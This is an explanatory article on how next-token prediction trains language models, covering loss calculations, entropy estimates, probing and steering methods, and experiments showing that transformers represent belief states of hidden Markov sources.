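# Next-token prediction: how it trains large language models and what it teaches them beyond the text

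## How a model is trained to predict the next token

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers give the model most of its knowledge through next-token prediction, without entering the rules of grammar or the dates of wars by hand. They feed the network text that people have already written, check how much probability it gave the token that actually came next, and change the network's internal numbers slightly so that this token would have received more. They repeat this for billions or trillions of tokens.

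Predicting the next token can teach a model more than which words tend to appear together. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with sentences missing their last word. To complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to know that all three are flowers. "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" calls for a fact about literature. The model can also pick up writers' habits. If "The professor said that" is usually followed by "he" in the training text, the model may learn to associate professors with men.

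Examples like these show that knowledge would improve the predictions. A particular network might acquire that knowledge, or it might find a simpler way to make the same prediction. Only experiments can determine which, and to understand them, readers need to know what training does to the network.

### From text to probabilities

The training data is mostly text from the web. Jurafsky and Martin describe two collections: C4, which has 156 billion tokens of English, and Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens that also includes academic papers, code, books and social media posts. Developers remove duplicate pages and boilerplate and try to filter out poor writing. A program called the tokenizer then splits the remaining text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes. The vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens, usually has between 30,000 and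 100,000 entries, according to Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. The tokenizer of OLMo 2, a model with openly available training data, has 100,278 tokens, and each covers an average of 4.79 characters of web text, according to Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) in *Large language models and the entropy of English*.

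The context is everything that comes before the token to be predicted. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training changes; a small model has about a billion of them. From the context and the parameters the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and they all add up to one:

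pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A model that does nothing except this also gives a probability to every possible text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

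P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the exact probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, once "all" is in the context, gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Predicting one token at a time is therefore a way to model entire documents in steps small enough to train on.

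### The loss and one update, with numbers

Products of thousands of small probabilities are awkward to handle, so the training procedure takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverses the sign, which turns the task into making a number small. The result is the cross-entropy loss. For a text with T predictions it is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over tokens. At a single position, the loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the 100,278 tokens in OLMo's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.5.

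Gradient descent lowers the loss. The gradient describes how fast the loss would rise if each quantity were increased a little, and a step of gradient descent moves each quantity in the direction that reduces the loss. For each token's logit, the gradient is the probability the model gave that token minus a target, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives this gradient and the updates that follow from it.

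Suppose there are three candidates with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the text continues with B.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Target | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

Before the update, the loss is −log 0.245, or 1.41. A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits, which raises B's probability from 0.245 to 0.551 and lowers the loss to 0.60. Most of B's gain comes from A, the incorrect token that had been most likely, while C hardly changes. The loss formula includes only the correct token's probability, but the other probabilities fall because they must all add up to one; *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes this point about softmax. The correction also shrinks as the prediction improves.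 A second step on the same example would raise B's logit by 0.449, compared with 0.755 in the first, and if B's probability reached 0.99, the next step would raise its logit by only 0.01.

A real model computes its logits afresh for every context from parameters that all contexts share, so training cannot adjust the logits directly the way this example does. Instead, backpropagation works backwards from the error on the logits through each layer of the network to find how much each parameter contributed. Training then changes each parameter by a small amount, which can also change the logits for other texts.

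The consequence is easiest to see in the last layer of the network. The model condenses the context into a list of numbers, a vector f, and each token i in the vocabulary has its own vector of weights wᵢ. Multiplying f and wᵢ entry by entry and summing the results gives the token's logit. A gradient step changes wᵢ by the error on token i times f. This also changes the token's logit in any other context, with vector g, by the same error times the overlap between f and g, which is computed in the same way as the logit. Suppose both vectors have length 1, their overlap is 0.8, and the other context also started with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The step that raised the probability of B from 0.245 to 0.551 in the first context then raises it to about 0.49 in the second, even though the model was never trained on B in that context. If the overlap were zero, the step would leave the second context's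 probabilities unchanged.

In a full network, the update also changes how the earlier layers compute f, so training on one example can affect the prediction for another in many more ways. Ren and Sutherland worked out the general rule, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. To a first approximation, the effect is the product of three things: the error on the training example, a measure of how similarly the two inputs depend on the parameters, and a term that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. What the model learns from one sentence therefore also changes its predictions for sentences it processes in a similar way. This is useful when the sentences really are alike, but harmful when the network processes them similarly despite their differences.

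This spreading also makes training more than a record of frequencies. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) notes that a model able to represent any function would achieve the lowest possible loss on the training text by reproducing, for each context, how often each token followed it in the data. But contexts hardly ever repeat. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are more than 10²² possible sequences of just five tokens, while Dolma has 3 × 10¹² tokens. A table of these frequencies would have no entries for almost any context of useful length. To predict new text, a model has to carry something over from contexts in its training data to contexts that weren't there, and what it carries over is an open question.

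### Teacher forcing, and why every position counts

When a model trains on the sentence "So long and thanks for all", it makes one prediction after "So", another after "So long", and so on to the end. If it puts most of its probability on "far" after "So", it incurs a loss, but the context for its next prediction is still the true beginning, "So long". This method, called teacher forcing, bases each prediction on the true preceding tokens and never on the model's own output.

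Because the true text is available in advance, teacher forcing lets a model make all its predictions for a text at once. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process all positions of a text in parallel. In the version that language models use, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. One pass over a text of 4,096 tokens, the length that OLMo 2 uses in pretraining, therefore gives 4,096 predictions, each with an error to learn from. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes code in which a single call compares the logits at all positions with the tokens that followed. No one has to label the data, since the correct answer is always the next token in the text. However, training differs from use, where the model has to continue from its own output, including its errors. On at least one path-finding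 task, teacher forcing keeps the model from learning the solution at all.

Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tracked how well it predicted tokens with different amounts of context. With short contexts, the model came close to its final performance early in training. The benefit of long contexts, where a token depends on something hundreds or thousands of characters back, grew much more slowly and was still growing late in training.

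When the loss has fallen as far as the developers' budget allows, they have a base model.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers can continue the same text in different ways. Kong and colleagues use the example "Yesterday, the weather was", which could go on with "nice" or "bad". If half of all writers chose each word, the best forecast would give each a probability of one half, and its loss would be 0.69 every time. A model that gave "nice" a probability of 0.9 and "bad" 0.1 would have a loss of 0.11 when the next word was "nice" but 2.30 when it was "bad", or 1.20 on average. In general, the expected loss is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is to an ideal predictor with the same context, plus a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce only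 the penalty, so the entropy is the lowest expected loss a model can reach.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and was told the correct letter after each guess. In one passage of 129 characters, counting spaces, the guesser got 89 right, or 69 per cent. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In a second version, the guesser kept trying until the letter was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and eight took more than five.

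To estimate entropy from these counts, Shannon imagined a twin of the guesser who would always guess identically. The twin could reconstruct the passage from just the list of how many guesses each letter took. The list must therefore contain all the information in the text, and it is easy to compress because it consists mostly of ones. Shannon used the frequencies of the guess numbers to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy. If all 27 characters (26 letters and the space) were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters and got 80 of 100 right at the first attempt, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries something like one bit per letter and is roughly 75 per cent redundant.

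Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions and arrived at an estimate of 1.22 bits per character. That figure relies on extrapolating to unlimited context; the lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41, and they could not stop participants from looking the passages up. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) stresses that Shannon's guessers only had to rank letters by likelihood, whereas a language model has to assign each option a probability. A later experiment by Cover and King, which Ren and colleagues describe, is closer to the model's task because its subjects placed bets on every possible character. The estimates for twelve of the subjects ran from 1.29 to 1.90 bits.

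Language models give similar estimates. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and found an average loss of 2.56 per token, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, so the true entropy may be lower. Scheibner and colleagues found that four models fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and kept improving up to about 10,000 characters. The improvement seemed to level off for poetry but not for web text. They consider their results compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character would approach zero as context grew without limit. Some uncertainty still remains for any context a real model has.

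The slow improvement over thousands of characters suggests that a model might learn more than spelling and grammar, which depend on nearby text. Anything that still helps to predict a word 10,000 characters later must be a property of the whole document, such as its subject, plot or author.

### What post-training adds

A base model continues documents. If its context is a question, the most likely continuation may be a correct answer, but it may also be the next question on an exam paper or a confident but wrong forum reply. The loss does not favour a true continuation over a false one that people write more often. Developers who want an assistant therefore train the model further, in later stages called post-training.

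Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two stages of training after pretraining. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls this stage no different from pretraining, which is right about the mathematics, though the training text is different. In preference alignment, people usually compare two responses to the same request, and the model trains towards the kind they prefer and away from the kind they reject.

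Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has also become central for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, a post on a personal blog, presents this method and pretraining side by side as short computer programs. Both contain a step that makes a given token more likely in a given context. Pretraining does this for tokens that occurred in the data, while reinforcement learning does it for tokens in attempts that worked. McGoldrick compares a chess program that predicts what a grandmaster would play with one that has explored games itself and picks the move most likely to win. It would be odd to call the second program a predictor of moves, even though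 it also outputs one move at a time.

The two methods are mathematically closer than this suggests. *Diversity or Precision?* rewrites the cross-entropy loss as a form of reinforcement learning in which the model draws a token at random and receives a reward only if the token matches the text. The reward is one divided by the token's probability, so less probable tokens earn larger rewards when they match. For B in the example above, the reward would be about 4.1. The methods differ mainly in who writes the text and who judges it. McGoldrick's ideal chess player has also seen every possible game, whereas a language model explores only the attempts it has a real chance of writing. This is one reason researchers argue over how much of its reasoning comes from reinforcement learning.

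A finished assistant has been trained on prediction at a vast scale and then in other ways, so its behaviour alone does not show what it learned at each stage. Experiments on base models, or on small models trained only on prediction, give cleaner evidence about what prediction teaches.

### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

People often call language models "just next-token predictors", and much of the argument over the phrase comes from its three meanings. It can describe the training task, in which case it is accurate for a base model but incomplete for an assistant.

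The term can also refer to the output format. A model in use computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one, the chosen token joins the context, and the cycle repeats. Every model discussed so far works this way, however it was trained, so the term in this sense implies very little about a model. The sampling program also has settings that change the output without changing the model. For instance, dividing the logits by 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" in the textbook's example from 0.44 to 0.59, which makes the output more predictable.

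The third meaning concerns the inner computation, the steps between reading the context and producing the logits. Training on prediction can produce a network whose internal steps don't resemble a table of word frequencies, even though the phrase suggests looking up which word usually follows. Scott Alexander defends this point by analogy with evolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). Evolution selected human beings only for survival and reproduction, he argues, yet it produced a brain that can do arithmetic, and a person solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction.

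His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They studied how Claude predicts where a line break will fall in a text of fixed width, which is a literal case of next-token prediction. They found that the model represents the relevant quantities as positions along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. No one designed this method; training produced it because it lowered the loss.

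The argument shows that one can't infer a network's inner computation from its training task alone. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that a network trained on prediction contains a model of the world. The network might contain one, or a collection of shortcuts, and quite possibly both in different places. Alexander says only that the inside "probably looks like a world-model", and finding out requires examining the network.

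### Linear probes and steering

While a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers at every token. These are the activations. A linear probe tests whether someone could read a given piece of information from them. The researcher runs the network on many texts for which the answer is known, say whether a review is favourable, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a weighted sum to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, gives the general form:

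ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here W holds the fitted weights, b is a constant, and g turns the result into a label such as "favourable". Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe then gives correct answers for texts not used in the fitting, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. The probe is deliberately simple, because a powerful enough probe could work out anything the original text implies, and its success would then reflect its own abilities.

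Even simple probes need a comparison, because they can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which the researcher assigns the labels at random and fits the probe again. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a probe that does well on these meaningless labels has memorised them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) quotes a result from Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on the control labels. The difference was much clearer in the amount of information needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the control labels. A failed probe shows only that a weighted sum at that layer did not find the information.

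Even when a probe passes these checks, the network may not use the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by deleting a property from the activations and measuring how the network's output changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much deleting it changed the output. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a language model's activations at one sentence in a short list, then asked the model to locate the disturbance. A linear probe could recover the location even in cases where the model answered incorrectly.

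To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. The most common way is steering. The researcher takes a direction v in activation space, often one that a probe has found, and replaces h with h + αv while the network is running, where α sets the strength of the push. If v carries information that the network relies on, the output should change predictably. For example, a push towards "favourable" should make the model continue the text as though the review were favourable. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) surveys work that has used probe directions in this way, but steering does not always succeed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. Probes worked in both. Intervening along a single direction had a selective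 effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, which was not statistically different from zero, and intervening on more directions at once did not produce a selective effect either. The paper attributes this to BAGEL holding the information in a form entangled with its general abilities.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. Interventions need controls, because a large enough change to a network's internal representations in almost any direction will alter its output. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared removing the directions that carry a property with removing the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does as much damage, the experiment shows that the network is fragile but not how it uses the property.

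## Sequences from a known hidden source: why good prediction can require inferring what the text does not show

In March 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, why he thought that predicting text better means understanding it better. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an edited transcript of the conversation, includes his example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the culprit, and the reader has to predict the next word. The reader can tell from the grammar that it will be a name, but having worked out who committed the crime helps them predict which one.

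Sutskever applied this to text in general. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and he included people's hopes and motives in that process. The same year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". In his view, compressing the statistics of a text well requires finding what caused them.

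Inferring what the text does not show improves prediction under three conditions. The text must have a hidden state, meaning a fact about its source that affects the words without appearing among them, such as who committed a murder. That fact must change the probability of some later token, and the text so far must contain evidence about it. A predictor can then use the evidence to form a belief state, its probabilities over the possible hidden states, and will have a lower expected loss than a predictor that ignores the evidence. This is a mathematical result about very good predictors, and a particular network might learn something cruder.

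There are many cruder ways to predict the culprit in a detective novel than following the clues. Suppose a book has five suspects. A model with only the list of suspects to go on would give the culprit a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61 at that word. If it had also learned that the first person the police arrest is usually innocent, it might give the culprit 0.4, which would reduce the loss to 0.92. A model that followed the clues and gave the culprit 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11. In this example, almost half of the possible reduction in loss comes from a pattern in the genre and doesn't require following the clues. And if the training data contained many copies of the novel, or reviews that gave away the ending, the model may have memorised the name.

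Real deduction also barely lowers the average loss over a whole text. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a deduction, and making it raises the probability the model assigns to that token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss at that token falls by log 9, or about 2.2, which lowers the average over the 10,000 tokens by only about 0.0002. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.56 per token on Reddit stories. A developer watching the average loss would be unlikely to notice that the model had learned to make such deductions.

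Gradient descent can still respond to it, because the error at the culprit's name is as large as at any other correct token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1. In a collection the size of Dolma, which has three trillion tokens, one token in 10,000 is 300 million chances to learn. How much the model learns then depends largely on whether these cases have enough in common for an update on one to help with the others.

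### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that prediction can keep teaching a model beyond the abilities of the people whose text it predicts. His plainest example is a list on the internet that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Suppose the writer picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,051. A model reading from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer can still multiply them quickly, but factoring the product is beyond any practical method.

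Text is also harder to predict than to write when it records something its author did not have to work out. A scientist copies experimental results from the instruments and a reporter writes down the day's events, but a predictor has to forecast both. Writers may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. Even a person's mistakes are harder to predict than to make. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make, and who can play the part without being as error-prone herself.

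Once 8,051 appears in the text, its prime factors are certain, so only their order adds to the text's entropy, which is the floor under the loss. An ideal predictor would have almost no loss on the factors, but a real model with limited computation may predict large ones little better than if they were random.

Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Commenters under the post objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Predicting what one's own retina will register next also has no upper limit, but a person only has to do it well enough to get by. His defence in the comments relies on the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to do the task perfectly, so the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. That claim holds up, but it leaves open how far any given network will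 get, and Yudkowsky himself writes that GPT won't factor large products.

The New Savanna blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) raises a different objection, that Sutskever conflates the world with people's ideas of it. On this view, a model trained on text might recover the ideas but has no access to the reality they are about. The objection is right about anything that writers all get wrong in the same way or never notice, because the text would be the same whatever the truth was. It is too strong for text that the world shapes more directly, such as a log of temperature readings, which depends on the weather as well as on what the person who kept it believed.

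The post also points out that no one can reconcile the views of flat-earthers with those of astronomers. This is less of a problem for a predictor than for someone seeking the truth, because the predictor only has to infer which kind of author wrote the text. It is a bigger problem for Sutskever's further claim to Patel that a good enough model could extrapolate to a person with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". The loss rewards accurate predictions of the people who wrote the training text, so we would need separate evidence that a model can extrapolate to someone who never existed.

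### Keeping track of a source with three states

The argument is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can list the hidden states behind the internet. Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore built their own sources and trained small transformers on the output in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). Each source is a hidden Markov model, a machine with a few internal states. At every step it emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The transformer receives the tokens but not the states.

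Because the researchers know the machine, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe after any sequence. When a predictor with belief state η reads the token x, its new belief state should be

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

This formula applies Bayes' rule once per token. η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by this table gives, for each state, the probability that the source emitted x and ended up there. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of these probabilities, and dividing by it makes them sum to one.

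One example is a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit forever, as in 010011010. It has three states, S0, S1 and SR, in which the next bit is 0, 1 or random, respectively. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point initially assigns each state a probability of one third.

If the first token is 1, the source cannot have been in S0. It was either in S1, which always emits 1 and leads to SR, or in SR, which emits 1 half the time and leads to S0. The first case contributes 1/3 and the second 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 in SR and 1/3 in S0. If the next token is 0, the source moved either from S0 to S1, which contributes 1/3, or from SR to S0, which contributes half of 2/3, also 1/3. S0 and S1 are therefore equally likely after "10". The same steps for "01" leave only SR.

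| Text so far | Belief in S0 | Belief in S1 | Belief in SR | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three histories lead to the same forecast for the next token, but to different forecasts for the token after it. A predictor that treated "10" and "01" as the same history would still predict the next token equally well. Suppose that token is 0, so that the text now reads either "100" or "010". The source must emit 1 after "100" and 0 after "010". The two sequences are equally common, so a predictor that can't distinguish them can only give each token a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69 on a token that it could have predicted with certainty.

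Predicting the sequence also takes more states than generating it. The source needs three, while an ideal predictor passes through seven belief states, because it has to represent uncertainty about the source's position in the cycle until it has identified that position. This is a small, exact example of Yudkowsky's point that a text can be harder to predict than to write.

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that if a network's internal summary merges histories with different next-token probabilities, no later processing of that summary can make up the loss. Hong adds that a summary can be good enough to predict the next token but not the whole future. A recurrent network carries only a running summary from one token to the next, so to predict perfectly it has to keep every distinction that will matter later. A transformer can look back at earlier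 positions, so after "100" it could reread the 1 and the first 0, even if it had not worked out the belief state when it first processed them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is much less clear for transformers and treat the presence of belief states in them as a hypothesis to test.

### A fractal in 64 dimensions

The main experiment used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state nine times out of ten. Each state has a different most likely token, which it emits about 77 per cent of the time, so the tokens never fully determine which state the source is in. If the predictor starts with a belief of one third in each state, the formula gives a belief of 0.85 in A's state after a single A. A second A raises this to 0.97. If a B follows the first A instead, the belief in A's state drops to 0.36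 and the belief in B's state rises to 0.59.

Three probabilities that add up to one need only two coordinates, so every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces copies inside copies, and the points form a fractal. Predicting that this pattern will appear in a network is demanding, because something so intricate would be unlikely to appear there by accident.

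The transformer had four layers, used 64 numbers to represent each token at each layer, and read at most ten tokens at a time. After training it on next-token prediction, Shai and colleagues ran it on all possible inputs and recorded the activations in its final layer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities of the correct belief state from these 64 numbers. The probe identified a plane in the activation space on which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

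A fitted map with 64 inputs might produce the expected shape even from data that didn't contain it, so the researchers added controls. They repeated the fit at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually and became more accurate as the loss fell. Fitting the probe on 20 per cent of the data and testing it on the other 80 per cent gave about the same error as fitting it on everything. Finally, they kept the fractal but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point. The probe then placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle, which minimises the error when the labels are meaningless. This test serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

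These controls do not rule out a simpler explanation. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. A weighted sum of the next-token probabilities therefore recovers the belief state. Training pushes the transformer towards those probabilities, so a fractal close to its output might reflect only good next-token prediction.

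The second source distinguishes between the two possibilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a predictor has identified its place in this cycle and has just read the first random bit. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But to predict the token after that, the predictor must have retained the first bit, because the first two bits together determine the third. An ideal predictor of this source has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities.

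Shai and colleagues used the probe to measure the distances between the transformer's representations of pairs of these belief states. They compared these distances with those between the correct belief states and those between the correct next-token probabilities. The match was close for the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and much weaker for the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The transformer represented histories differently even when the differences between them did not affect its next prediction.

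Unexpectedly, the probe could recover the 36 belief states only from all the layers joined together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. The failure at the final layer is easier to explain. Its activations only have to yield the logits for the next token, so a distinction that does not affect those logits can disappear by then. Joining the layers also gives the probe several times as many numbers to fit with, and the shuffled and held-out tests that Shai and colleagues describe are for Mess3. The 36-state result therefore has weaker controls, although it matters more for the argument.

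Shai and colleagues also cite two entries from a research sprint on the same sources. Keenan Pepper found the belief states in recurrent networks. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the two-bits-and-comparison source perfectly, but its belief states could not be read with a weighted sum. Perfect prediction therefore does not require the linear arrangement that gradient descent found. None of this establishes that the trained transformers use their belief states. Shai and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the predictions changed, or identify a mechanism that updates the belief states.

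### Which distinctions the loss rewards

A source with three states has no irrelevant facts, whereas the world is full of things that make no difference to any text. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out which facts next-token training gives a network reason to keep apart. In this framework a representation sorts the possible states of the world into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. The lowest loss that any predictor can reach with a given grouping is

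L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

where Y is the next token, C the context, W the true state of the world and X the group that the representation assigns to it. The first term is the entropy that would remain even for someone who knew the state of the world. The second is the cost of merging states, measured as the information that the exact state would add about the next token for someone who already had the context and the group. It is zero only if states in the same group always give the same next-token probabilities in the contexts that occur in training.

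Suppose a defendant is equally likely to have committed a crime or not, and a representation merges these two states of the world. In a certain context, the next word is "guilty" with probability 0.9 if he did it and 0.1 if he did not, and otherwise "innocent". A predictor that merges the states can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A predictor that distinguishes them has an average loss of 0.33. Merging the states therefore adds an average of 0.37 to the loss in this context. If the context occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the overall average loss rises by 0.00004.

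Dalla Riva uses this decomposition to state when training favours representations that track the world. The difference between two states has to affect the next token in contexts that the training text contains. If it affects only kinds of text that the developers left out, or no text at all, separating the states does not reduce the training loss. The network also has to be large enough to separate all the states that matter, and it needs enough data. In a simple version of Dalla Riva's bound, the number of examples that suffices to find the right grouping of states grows with the inverse square of the smallest increase in loss from a wrong grouping. When optimisation is exact, halving that increase therefore quadruples the number of examples that suffices.

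That bound assumes an ideal predictor on top of each grouping and does not describe gradient descent in a real network. Dalla Riva regards it as mainly conceptual, partly because the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of states. With 20 states, there are about 5 × 10¹³.

Any pressure towards simpler representations should first remove the distinctions that improve prediction only slightly, and Dalla Riva suspects that these include some of the most useful ones. Whether a proof is valid or a program correct may have only a small effect on the next token, even though it matters a great deal to the reader. Post-training can reward such distinctions directly, but prompting cannot create them, because if a network responds identically to two states in every context, no prompt will make it tell them apart.

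Dalla Riva checked the decomposition on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the language of the text as the state of the world. As the set of contexts grew, the number of groups that a lossless representation had to keep separate rose from one to five, and the loss from merging them matched the formula. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence about large models. The formula also does not describe how a network organises what it distinguishes. A network could give every state an arbitrary label and memorise what follows each one, so a predictor can be accurate and still miss the underlying law, as with planetary orbits.

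### From toy sources to language

Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. They argue that a model capable of the lowest possible loss needs at least as many dimensions as the simplest version of its source has states. Natural language would require far more dimensions than any network has, so a language model could hold only a compressed belief state, and their theory does not yet specify which parts it would keep. No one can calculate the correct belief state for a page of a novel either, so there is no target for training a probe. Real models also have well above the lowest possible loss that the argument assumes.

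Two findings from language models fit the theory but don't test it. *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023), which Shai and colleagues cite, found that the activations at a single token carry information about several tokens ahead. For tokens further ahead, this information was easiest to read in the middle layers, which is consistent with the result for the 36 belief states. The Anthropic study of line breaks found that a model tracks the number of characters in the current line, which is not written in the text. But neither result involves probabilities over alternative hidden states, which would distinguish a belief state from other useful information about the text.

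Shai and colleagues also outline how their account could extend to human writers. A model would first have to infer what kind of person wrote the text and then what state that person was in, and its predictions should improve as it gets more evidence. Testing this idea on writers' intentions and beliefs requires texts for which someone knows what the writer intended and believed.

Board games are more complex than a three-state machine but simpler than English. In a game such as Othello, the moves so far determine the position, so the ideal belief state is the board. There are too many positions for a network to give each one its own dimension, so it would have to store the board in a more compact form. But a researcher can still calculate the correct board after every move and look for it in the activations.

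## A model trained on Othello moves and the board it never saw

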